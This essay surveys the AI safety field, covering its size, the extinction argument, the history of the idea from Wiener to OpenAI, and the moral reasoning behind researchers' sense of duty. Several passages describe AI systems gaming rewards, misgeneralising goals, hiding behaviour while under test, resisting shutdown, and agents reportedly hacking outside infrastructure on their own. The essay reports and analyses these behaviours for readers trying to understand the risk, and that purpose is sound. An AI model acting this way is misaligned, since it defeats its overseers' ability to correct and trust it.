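# Why people who work on AI safety feel responsible and pressed for time, and how their culture of concern developed

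## Who works on AI safety, and what are they afraid of?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, here mainly very capable ones. Many people in the field believe that a future system could kill everyone, that they have a personal duty to help prevent this, and that they may have only a few years to do it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

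Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where Coxon had worked earlier. Coxon's post is an insider warning, a public statement of danger by a current or former employee of such a lab. Hubinger said that the models of 2026 pose no extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same. Coxon worries about a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

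### Jobs, employers and numbers

People in AI safety do several different jobs. Technical researchers try to understand how models work inside and to train them to behave as intended. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with weapons. Policy staff write proposals for governments and companies. Organisers run the fellowships, student groups and grant funds that bring many newcomers into the field. Employers include the AI labs; nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do unaided; university groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

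People move between these places, and some have recently joined the labs. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, listed the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin among academics who had left their universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He worried that the labs were absorbing the outsiders best able to criticise them.

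Nobody knows how many people work on AI safety. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate*, from January 2023, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. The charity guessed, with much less confidence, that another 800 people worked in complementary roles.

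An organisation-by-organisation count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total is nearly triple that of an earlier edition, which gave 300 and 100 for 2022, but some of the increase comes from covering more organisations. The count omits several Chinese institutes and academics who do the same work without using the label. It also overcounts in places. For example, it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one member of staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of them work on the governance of very advanced AI.

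Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter that he was "pretty confident" that the people working on misalignment number "thousands rather than tens of thousands". For 2025, one to a few thousand is probably the most exact estimate anyone can give. The number has very likely risen since. The field's research fellowships expected to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the entire 2025 count, though not all of them will find or want a job in the field.

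Safety staff are a small minority within the labs on every count so far. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is a little over 3% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figure too low but declined to supply another. Anthropic argued that safety runs through all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure for the company, 119, "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risk. An outside count from 2025 had credited Anthropic with only 40 technical safety staff. Much of the difference comes from what each count included as safety work,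 since Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health.

The number of published papers on AI safety has grown faster. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to nearly 1,300. This nearly forty-fold rise doesn't measure growth in the number of worried people, because a researcher can publish on how to stop users from tricking a chatbot without believing that AI threatens humanity, and an abstract seldom shows whether its author believes this.

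### The central fear

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The fear behind most talk of extinction is that developers will fail at alignment with a system too capable for anyone to correct. Put as plainly as possible, it runs:

1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals that their developers intended.
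3. People fail to notice the wrong goals, or fail to correct them in time.
4. The result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and nobody can undo it.

The claim about capability is a forecast of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. People in the field use "timelines" to mean their estimates of when AI will reach this or some other high level, and short timelines create much of the sense of hurry. The usual reason for short timelines is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research faster. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was already scoring its models on an index of how well they contribute to building their successors. The newsletter adds that experts see a severe risk of losing control if models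 ever do this work without human involvement, and that the leading developers are racing to reach that point first.

A very capable system could have the wrong goals because developers shape a modern AI system by rewarding or correcting its behaviour during training, rather than writing goals into it line by line. The system develops whatever dispositions happened to earn the reward. Small systems have shown two ways for this to go wrong. One is reward misspecification, where the developers reward the wrong thing. Clark and Amodei (2016) described a program that learned a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. The boat circled to hit the same few targets repeatedly and never finished the race. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that coincided with it in training. Langosco and colleagues (2022)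 trained an agent in a game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run to the far end anyway.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe how the literature usually argues from examples like the boat in a video game to a machine that resists its makers. The argument is that as systems grow more capable, they also gain agency, roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions towards a distant goal without supervision. Nearly any distant goal is easier to reach with more resources, so agents with quite different goals would all tend to accumulate them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Humans need the same resources, so the agents would come into conflict with them. Each step is an inference about systems that do not exist yet, and a sceptic can reject any of them while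 accepting the boat and coin examples.

The worry about oversight starts with a common way developers correct models now, which is to have people rate their answers. This works because judging an answer is easier than producing one, but that advantage shrinks as the work gets harder to judge. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. In one proposal, called debate, a second system challenges the first one's answer and a person picks the winner. Such methods are difficult to test. Researchers usually pick a task where the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, and have the expert check the outcome. For a superintelligence there would be no such expert. Hubinger, who works on this problem, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

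There is already some evidence of trouble. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that deception, cheating and situational awareness had moved from theory to early observation within a year. The 2026 edition of his report warns that testing is getting harder because models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them. Coxon pointed to OpenAI agents that "hacked into third-party infrastructure entirely of their own accord", and called such events warning shots. These observations are evidence about whether people can oversee AI systems, but much weaker evidence about whether a failure would be irreversible. Coxon himself says that current models are not clever enough to outsmart people to that degree.

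This fear differs from ordinary worries about a dangerous technology because the harm could not be undone. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Engineers usually make aircraft and reactors safer by studying accidents, but this method fails if the first serious accident leaves no one able to study it. This is why people who work on AI safety are interested in pacing, which means limiting the speed of AI development, without necessarily stopping it, so that work on alignment has time to catch up.

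A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster is half-jokingly called their p(doom). Hubinger's is "more than 10%". The four steps help explain why these estimates differ so much between people who have read the same papers. All four have to hold, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of each, given the ones before it. Someone who gives every step 80% gets about 41%, and someone who gives every step 50% gets about 6%, which is still frightening if it is right.

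Two moral ideas come up constantly among people who work on AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, where effort does the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now. Longtermism greatly raises the stakes of extinction, because the loss then includes everyone who would otherwise have lived. Even without longtermism, anyone who accepts the four steps and expects the outcome within a decade or two has reason enough to worry about people now alive.

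### Misuse, power and war

Some of the other fears in the field could come true even if AI systems never rebel. One is misuse, in which someone uses an obedient system to hurt people. Bengio stresses in his report that AI's improved scientific abilities have heightened the threat of new biological weapons, and that attackers increasingly use AI in real cyberattacks. His example was the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. He said that models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block that help.

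Bengio also thinks the concentration of power gets too little attention. Companies could use AI to build or protect monopolies, and politicians could use it against their opponents to stay in office. Successful alignment would not prevent this and might make it worse, because a would-be autocrat would want a system that does what its owner intends.

Military use belongs partly under the same heading. Researchers' lists of catastrophic risks include autonomous warfare alongside bioterrorism and state surveillance, and Anthropic has insisted on red lines against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A Mint columnist points out that the company also sought and won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, and counts this against its moral claims, though a company can hold those red lines and still consider some military work acceptable.

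### What counts as AI safety

A largely separate research community, AI ethics, studies discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, and its members have often quarrelled with safety researchers. Silva found that 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, against 11% of safety papers, and that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. The contrast is real, but Silva's method exaggerates it. It put each paper in a single class and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a paper about discrimination was unlikely to be classed as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead scores each of 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, on the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety vocabulary, which allows a paper to fall between safety and ethics.

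Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the separation is a mistake. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so work on bias and privacy would count along with work on extinction. They find that many safety researchers would endorse this definition if asked but talk as if it were false, and they cite researchers' descriptions of their own field as evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, define the field by its benefits to society and then add an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards for what counts as knowledge, and say that its members generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. Treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would narrow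 the field in a different way, by excluding much of the philosophical argument on which the fear of extinction rests.

They defend the broad definition on the grounds that the concept should explain what unites the research everyone already calls AI safety, and should help to reduce harm. They argue that this research is united by harm prevention, and that a narrower label does damage because it influences which projects get money and which experts governments listen to. Their definition still excludes work on justice for people whom AI has harmed and work on using AI to help people flourish. The boundary is not entirely clear, however, because they place the private concentration of power inside the field and much philosophical work on power and legitimacy outside it.

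The broad definition is good advice for a government choosing whom to consult, because a ministry that hears only from people who worry about extinction will hear little about biased welfare algorithms. It is less useful for explaining why people like Coxon and Hubinger feel as they do. They are alarmed because they believe AI could end human life, and a researcher who audits hiring software may not share that belief.

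## Where did the concern come from?

Mathematicians and philosophers developed most of the argument for fearing advanced AI between 1960 and 2014, before the systems that people now apply it to existed. No single thinker had the whole idea at once, as Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of the early arguments. AI researchers then took up the argument, and some responded by founding companies to build the technology they feared.

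### Machines too fast to correct

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so always stays open to correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as mobility and captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they would do so only after it had finished what it was doing.

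Slow understanding is dangerous when a machine's instructions are slightly wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realizes he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot stop in time should give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The boat that circled for points showed the same problem 56 years later.

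Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's fear of extinction to Wiener's essay and reads it as a warning that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. The essay gives that reading some support, since Wiener compared machines to slaves and remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But most of his examples are machines that obey too literally and too fast, and he expected the human brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. It is also unclear how much he influenced later thinkers. A LessWrong user who posted about the essay was struck by how much it overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, which suggests that many members had reached those ideas without him.

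Wiener did share their sense of personal responsibility. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), quoted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he called the moral position of the field's founders "not very comfortable". He went on to say that they could not suppress the work, because this would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. People who build AI while fearing it still give much the same reason.

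### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, beginning a process now called recursive self-improvement. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Wiener had already explained why people might react too late, and Good added that they might get only one attempt, because the first such machine could quickly leave them far behind.

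The argument is weaker on speed than it looks. It shows that a machine of this kind could improve its own design, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so progress could slow down. It also assumes that the machine has whatever materials and time its designs require. Much of the present disagreement over recursive self-improvement is about these points.

Good was optimistic when he wrote his paper on ultraintelligent machines, which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that later writers usually leave out this sentence. They also tend to quote Good's famous line about the last invention that people need ever make without his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a biographical note written for a 1998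 award ceremony but not read aloud there, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge built on Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that popularised the word "Singularity" for the point at which machines overtake people. Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the more optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe", and compared their belief in the Singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues consider his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because nobody yet had a formal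 theory or observations to support such claims. Rees later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, began as an enthusiast. At 17, he posted an interim meaning of life to a mailing list: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he described the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to pursue it. He founded one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

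MIRI now says that its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Its official mission was more cautious. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute said on its tax forms that it aimed to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant roughly that the system would be good for people. Yudkowsky recalls that he had noticed a superintelligence might not be friendly but did not really believe anything could go wrong, which helps reconcile the two accounts.

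In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed to build in 1997. He concluded that, to the extent that the design made sense at all, it would have killed everyone. He realized that only a small fraction of the outcomes a powerful system might bring about would be good, and that he had not known how to produce one of them. He compared his plan to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head. He also refused to say "I almost destroyed the world", because that would have flattered him when his ego deserved a blow.

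AI researchers often told Yudkowsky that if they delayed to work on safety, less careful projects would beat them. He replied that they could easily imagine losing to a rival but could not really imagine making the fatal mistake themselves, and that being the best project would not save anyone if it was still not good enough. In the comments, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, called it risky to insist on solving safety first. He expected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that took this approach would probably not finish first. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to work on. Legg agreed with Yudkowsky about much of the danger, but they disagreed about whether people who worried about it should build AI.

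MIRI dates its shift to alignment, which it then called the Friendly AI problem, to the same period, between 2000 and 2003. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, at first on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts led to the founding in 2009 of LessWrong, a forum where people discussed both how to think clearly and what a superintelligence might do. Yudkowsky had described his own mistake as a failure of reasoning. For six years, he wrote, he had avoided "updating", or changing his beliefs as evidence came in. He insisted that an update had to change what he did next as well as what he thought.

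### Bostrom and the effective altruists

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, put these ideas in a form that academics could examine. He brought the term "existential risk" into use in a 2002 paper. In a 2003 paper, he argued that preventing extinction matters far more than reaching a good future sooner, because so many future lives depend on it. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports that the institute's seed money came from James Martin, a writer and entrepreneur whom Bostrom had impressed in conversation. It was a small part of Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford.

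Bostrom generalised what Yudkowsky had learned about his own design. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning. A very intelligent machine could therefore have a goal that people find worthless. In his example, a machine built to make paperclips turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Limiting the goal doesn't obviously help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may convert the planet into equipment for checking.

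An off switch is not an easy solution either. Burden and colleagues describe work by Nate Soares and others at MIRI on a machine with a shutdown button, in which the designer decides how highly the machine should value being shut down. The machine resists shutdown if the value is too low and tries to make people press the button if it is too high. If the values are set so that the machine is indifferent to being shut down, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

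Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined these arguments with one that made testing seem much less reassuring. A system that understood its situation might behave well while it was weak, because people would correct it if it misbehaved, and change only when they no longer could. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Bill Gates and Elon Musk also praised it, and Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

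The book was still a work of theory. Bostrom and his colleagues usually modelled a superintelligence as an agent that chooses whatever best serves a single goal. Burden and colleagues object that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave like this. Machines as capable as people might not either. The orthogonality thesis also implies only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, and doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

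Effective altruists were forming a movement in Oxford at the same time, and their main organisation shared offices with Bostrom's institute. Many of them first focused on global poverty, and some then accepted the longtermist case for making the prevention of extinction the top priority. The *Timeline of AI safety* says that connections between the two groups strengthened in 2013.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He doubted that giving it money would reduce the danger from AI, and suggested that people might build AI as a tool that gives answers, as a map service gives directions, rather than as an agent with its own aims. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of the risk. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led, made reducing the risk a priority, and in March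 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI.

### From philosophy to machine learning

Most AI researchers had paid little attention to these concerns. After 2012, however, neural networks, programs that learn from examples, began to improve very quickly at recognising images and playing games. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought leading AI researchers together with Bostrom, Musk and others at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The conference led to an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook.

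The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not say that AI might kill everyone, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer feared extinction. But the letter gave researchers a respectable way to work on AI safety. Within days, Musk pledged $10 million, and that summer the institute used part of it, with a contribution from Open Philanthropy, to fund 37 research projects.

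*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, translated the old worries into experiments that a machine learning researcher could run. Much of it concerns a robot that cleans an office:

- It might knock over a vase because its reward only covers the cleaning.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes or cover the mess up.
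- It has to learn what people want from the few occasions when they have time to check its work.
- While trying out new methods, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might behave dangerously on a factory floor because it learned its habits in an office.

A cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it shows the problem Wiener had described, in which a machine pursues a "colourful imitation" of the purpose people intended. Researchers could now test this problem on a computer. Amodei and his colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and they concentrated on accidents that ordinary systems might cause. This made the field much easier to join, but it left open how far success with a cleaning robot would help with a system that outwits its overseers.

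The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants drafted principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. These included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on systems that improve themselves. Hassabis and LeCun signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They had publicly agreed that a race would be dangerous, but the principles did not specify who should slow down or how others could tell whether they had.

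### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator and later co-founded OpenAI, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he emailed Elon Musk, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

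Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk worried that one company would control the most powerful technology ever made. He, Altman, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not need to earn a return for investors. Fear of AI was one motive, but the founders also expected enormous benefits, and the researchers wanted to work on what they considered the most interesting problem in the world.

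Altman's reasoning depends on the claims that nobody can prevent the technology and that a more careful developer makes the outcome better. Someone can accept both and still object that a new developer speeds up everyone else, which leaves less time for alignment. The founders answered partly that OpenAI would share its work widely. Yudkowsky and others thought sharing would make things worse if the main danger was that nobody knew how to control the machine.

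OpenAI tried to deal with the race in its Charter of April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

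This promise was unusual for any organisation, and hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, so giving up a race would now cost investors money. OpenAI had never publicly invoked the clause by November 2022, when ChatGPT made AI a mass product.

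MIRI, which had started the technical work on alignment, lost confidence in its own approach just as the companies were finding out how much their systems could do. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim".

### The physicists and biologists who came before

Altman spoke of a Manhattan Project, and the original is the best-known case of scientists who felt responsible for an invention. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its programme, and he left. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb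 would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

His departure did not delay the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city, and warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. A panel of senior physicists that included Robert Oppenheimer replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had published terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Officials held the petition back, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

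The scientists had more success after the war. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Scientists who had worked on the bomb project in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and later introduced its Doomsday Clock, which kept the public aware of the danger. In 1957 Rotblat helped to start the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists could talk privately about arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. These efforts did not prevent the arms race that the Franck committee had predicted.

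Unlike the physicists, biologists paused before doing the dangerous work. By 1974 they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, where the AI researchers would meet in 2017, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. The meeting largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so it succeeded on a fairly narrow question.

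The biologists' pause worked under conditions that AI companies do not share. Most of the laboratories were academic and relied on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. They lost little from a delay of some months except priority over rivals, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. A frontier lab that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor, possibly in another country. Biologists could also resume because they had a fair idea of how to contain a bacterium, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for containing a superintelligence.

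Unlike AI researchers, the physicists who built the bomb also worked on a secret state project, which their government could have stopped with an order. They knew fairly well what they were making, while the claim that AI could end humanity is still a forecast. A physicist who objected could resign or petition, but he could not raise private money and start a more careful bomb project of his own. AI researchers can do this, and in 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

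## Why does belief in the risk become a personal duty?

Believing that AI could kill everyone doesn't by itself oblige anyone to do something about it. Many people think nuclear war is a real possibility but don't work to prevent one. People in AI safety have four main reasons for seeing the risk as a personal duty. Some calculate that they would save more lives in this field than in any other. Some helped to build the technology and feel answerable for what it does. Some know things about it that the public doesn't. Others hold that whoever sees a problem stays responsible for it until someone has solved it, even if it is officially another person's job. One person can accept all four reasons, but they imply different duties and have different weaknesses.

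### The arithmetic of impact

The argument from impact starts with a question about careers: where would one more person do the most good? 80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, by how few people already work on them and by how far more work would help. It wants to find the ones "where additional people can usually make the biggest difference". An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, sets out how the three factors multiply. With people as the resource, the formula is:

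(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in people) × (% increase in people ÷ one extra person) = good done ÷ one extra person

Scale is how much good comes from solving each per cent of the problem. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is how much of the problem more people could solve by working on it. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the charity came to define it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one. Neglectedness is how much one person adds to the existing effort. A newcomer enlarges a field of 1,100 people by about 0.09%, but a field of a million by only 0.0001%.

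The scale of extinction is enormous even if only people now alive count. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, equates a 1% cut in the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone with saving about 80 million lives. To turn this into a figure for one person, suppose that the 1,100 people in the 2025 count of the field together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, an equal share is:

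0.01 × 8,200,000,000 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 75,000 expected lives each

"Expected" here means averaged over every possible outcome. In nearly all of them the work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but in a few it saves everyone. For comparison, Todd cites charities that can save a child's life for $3,000, so someone who gave them $10,000 a year for 40 years would save about 130 children. A person who believes both numbers will find it hard to justify staying in an ordinary job and donating.

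The figure of 75,000 lives depends almost entirely on the assumption that these people lower the risk by one percentage point, which nobody has measured. If they lower it by only 0.01 of a point, each person's share falls to about 750 lives, which is still more than the donor saves. But if their research also raises the risk by 0.02 of a point, because it helps dangerous systems arrive sooner, each person's share becomes about 750 expected deaths.

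Well-meaning people could easily increase the risk they are trying to reduce. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists training a model on people's ratings of its answers as a safety method. Companies now use this technique on most frontier models, and it also makes those models more pleasant to use and easier to sell. The article also warns that a developer may race ahead precisely because it thinks a rival's plans are riskier.

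A newcomer's impact also depends on how many people already work on the problem. If 10,000 people did, and it took another 10,000 to remove one more percentage point of risk, each newcomer's share would be 8,200 lives. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and says it would have to change its rankings if everyone followed them. It also doesn't want everyone to work on AI, because a person might have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, which can outweigh the choice of problem.

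Even very large numbers create a duty only if one also accepts a moral premise. The best-known one comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who in 1972 used the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, they ought to do it. But changing career is a bigger sacrifice than getting one's clothes wet, and the people saved can't be identified as the child can. Someone could therefore accept every figure above and still think that working on AI safety is admirable but optional.

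### Counting future people

Longtermism makes the number of lives at stake much larger. Todd asks readers to compare a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only the present generation matters, but vastly worse if future generations count, since it prevents all of them from existing. As a simplification, he suggests one generation per century for 100 million years, or a million generations. If each were as large as today's, an equal share of one percentage point would rise from 75,000 lives to about 75 billion.

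Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted on an even larger scale. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that an average of 10¹⁰ people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if future minds could run on computers.

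Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the probability that it happens at all by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or ten million years. So a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being should accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. Bostrom reduced this to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from extinction, though Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

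Bostrom's conclusion changes if nobody has a duty to people who might never exist. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person alive, a loss he compared with poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but wouldn't automatically come first. He added that advanced technology might let people alive today survive for an extremely long time. Someone who cares only about existing people would then have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the deaths from old age that delay would allow, so the argument for caution becomes partly an argument for speed.

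The longtermist calculation also assumes that humanity will be fairly safe once it survives AI. If every future century instead carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about ten more centuries, and the equal share would be around 750,000 lives instead of 75 billion. That is still ten times the figure for people alive today, but it doesn't outweigh every other moral concern.

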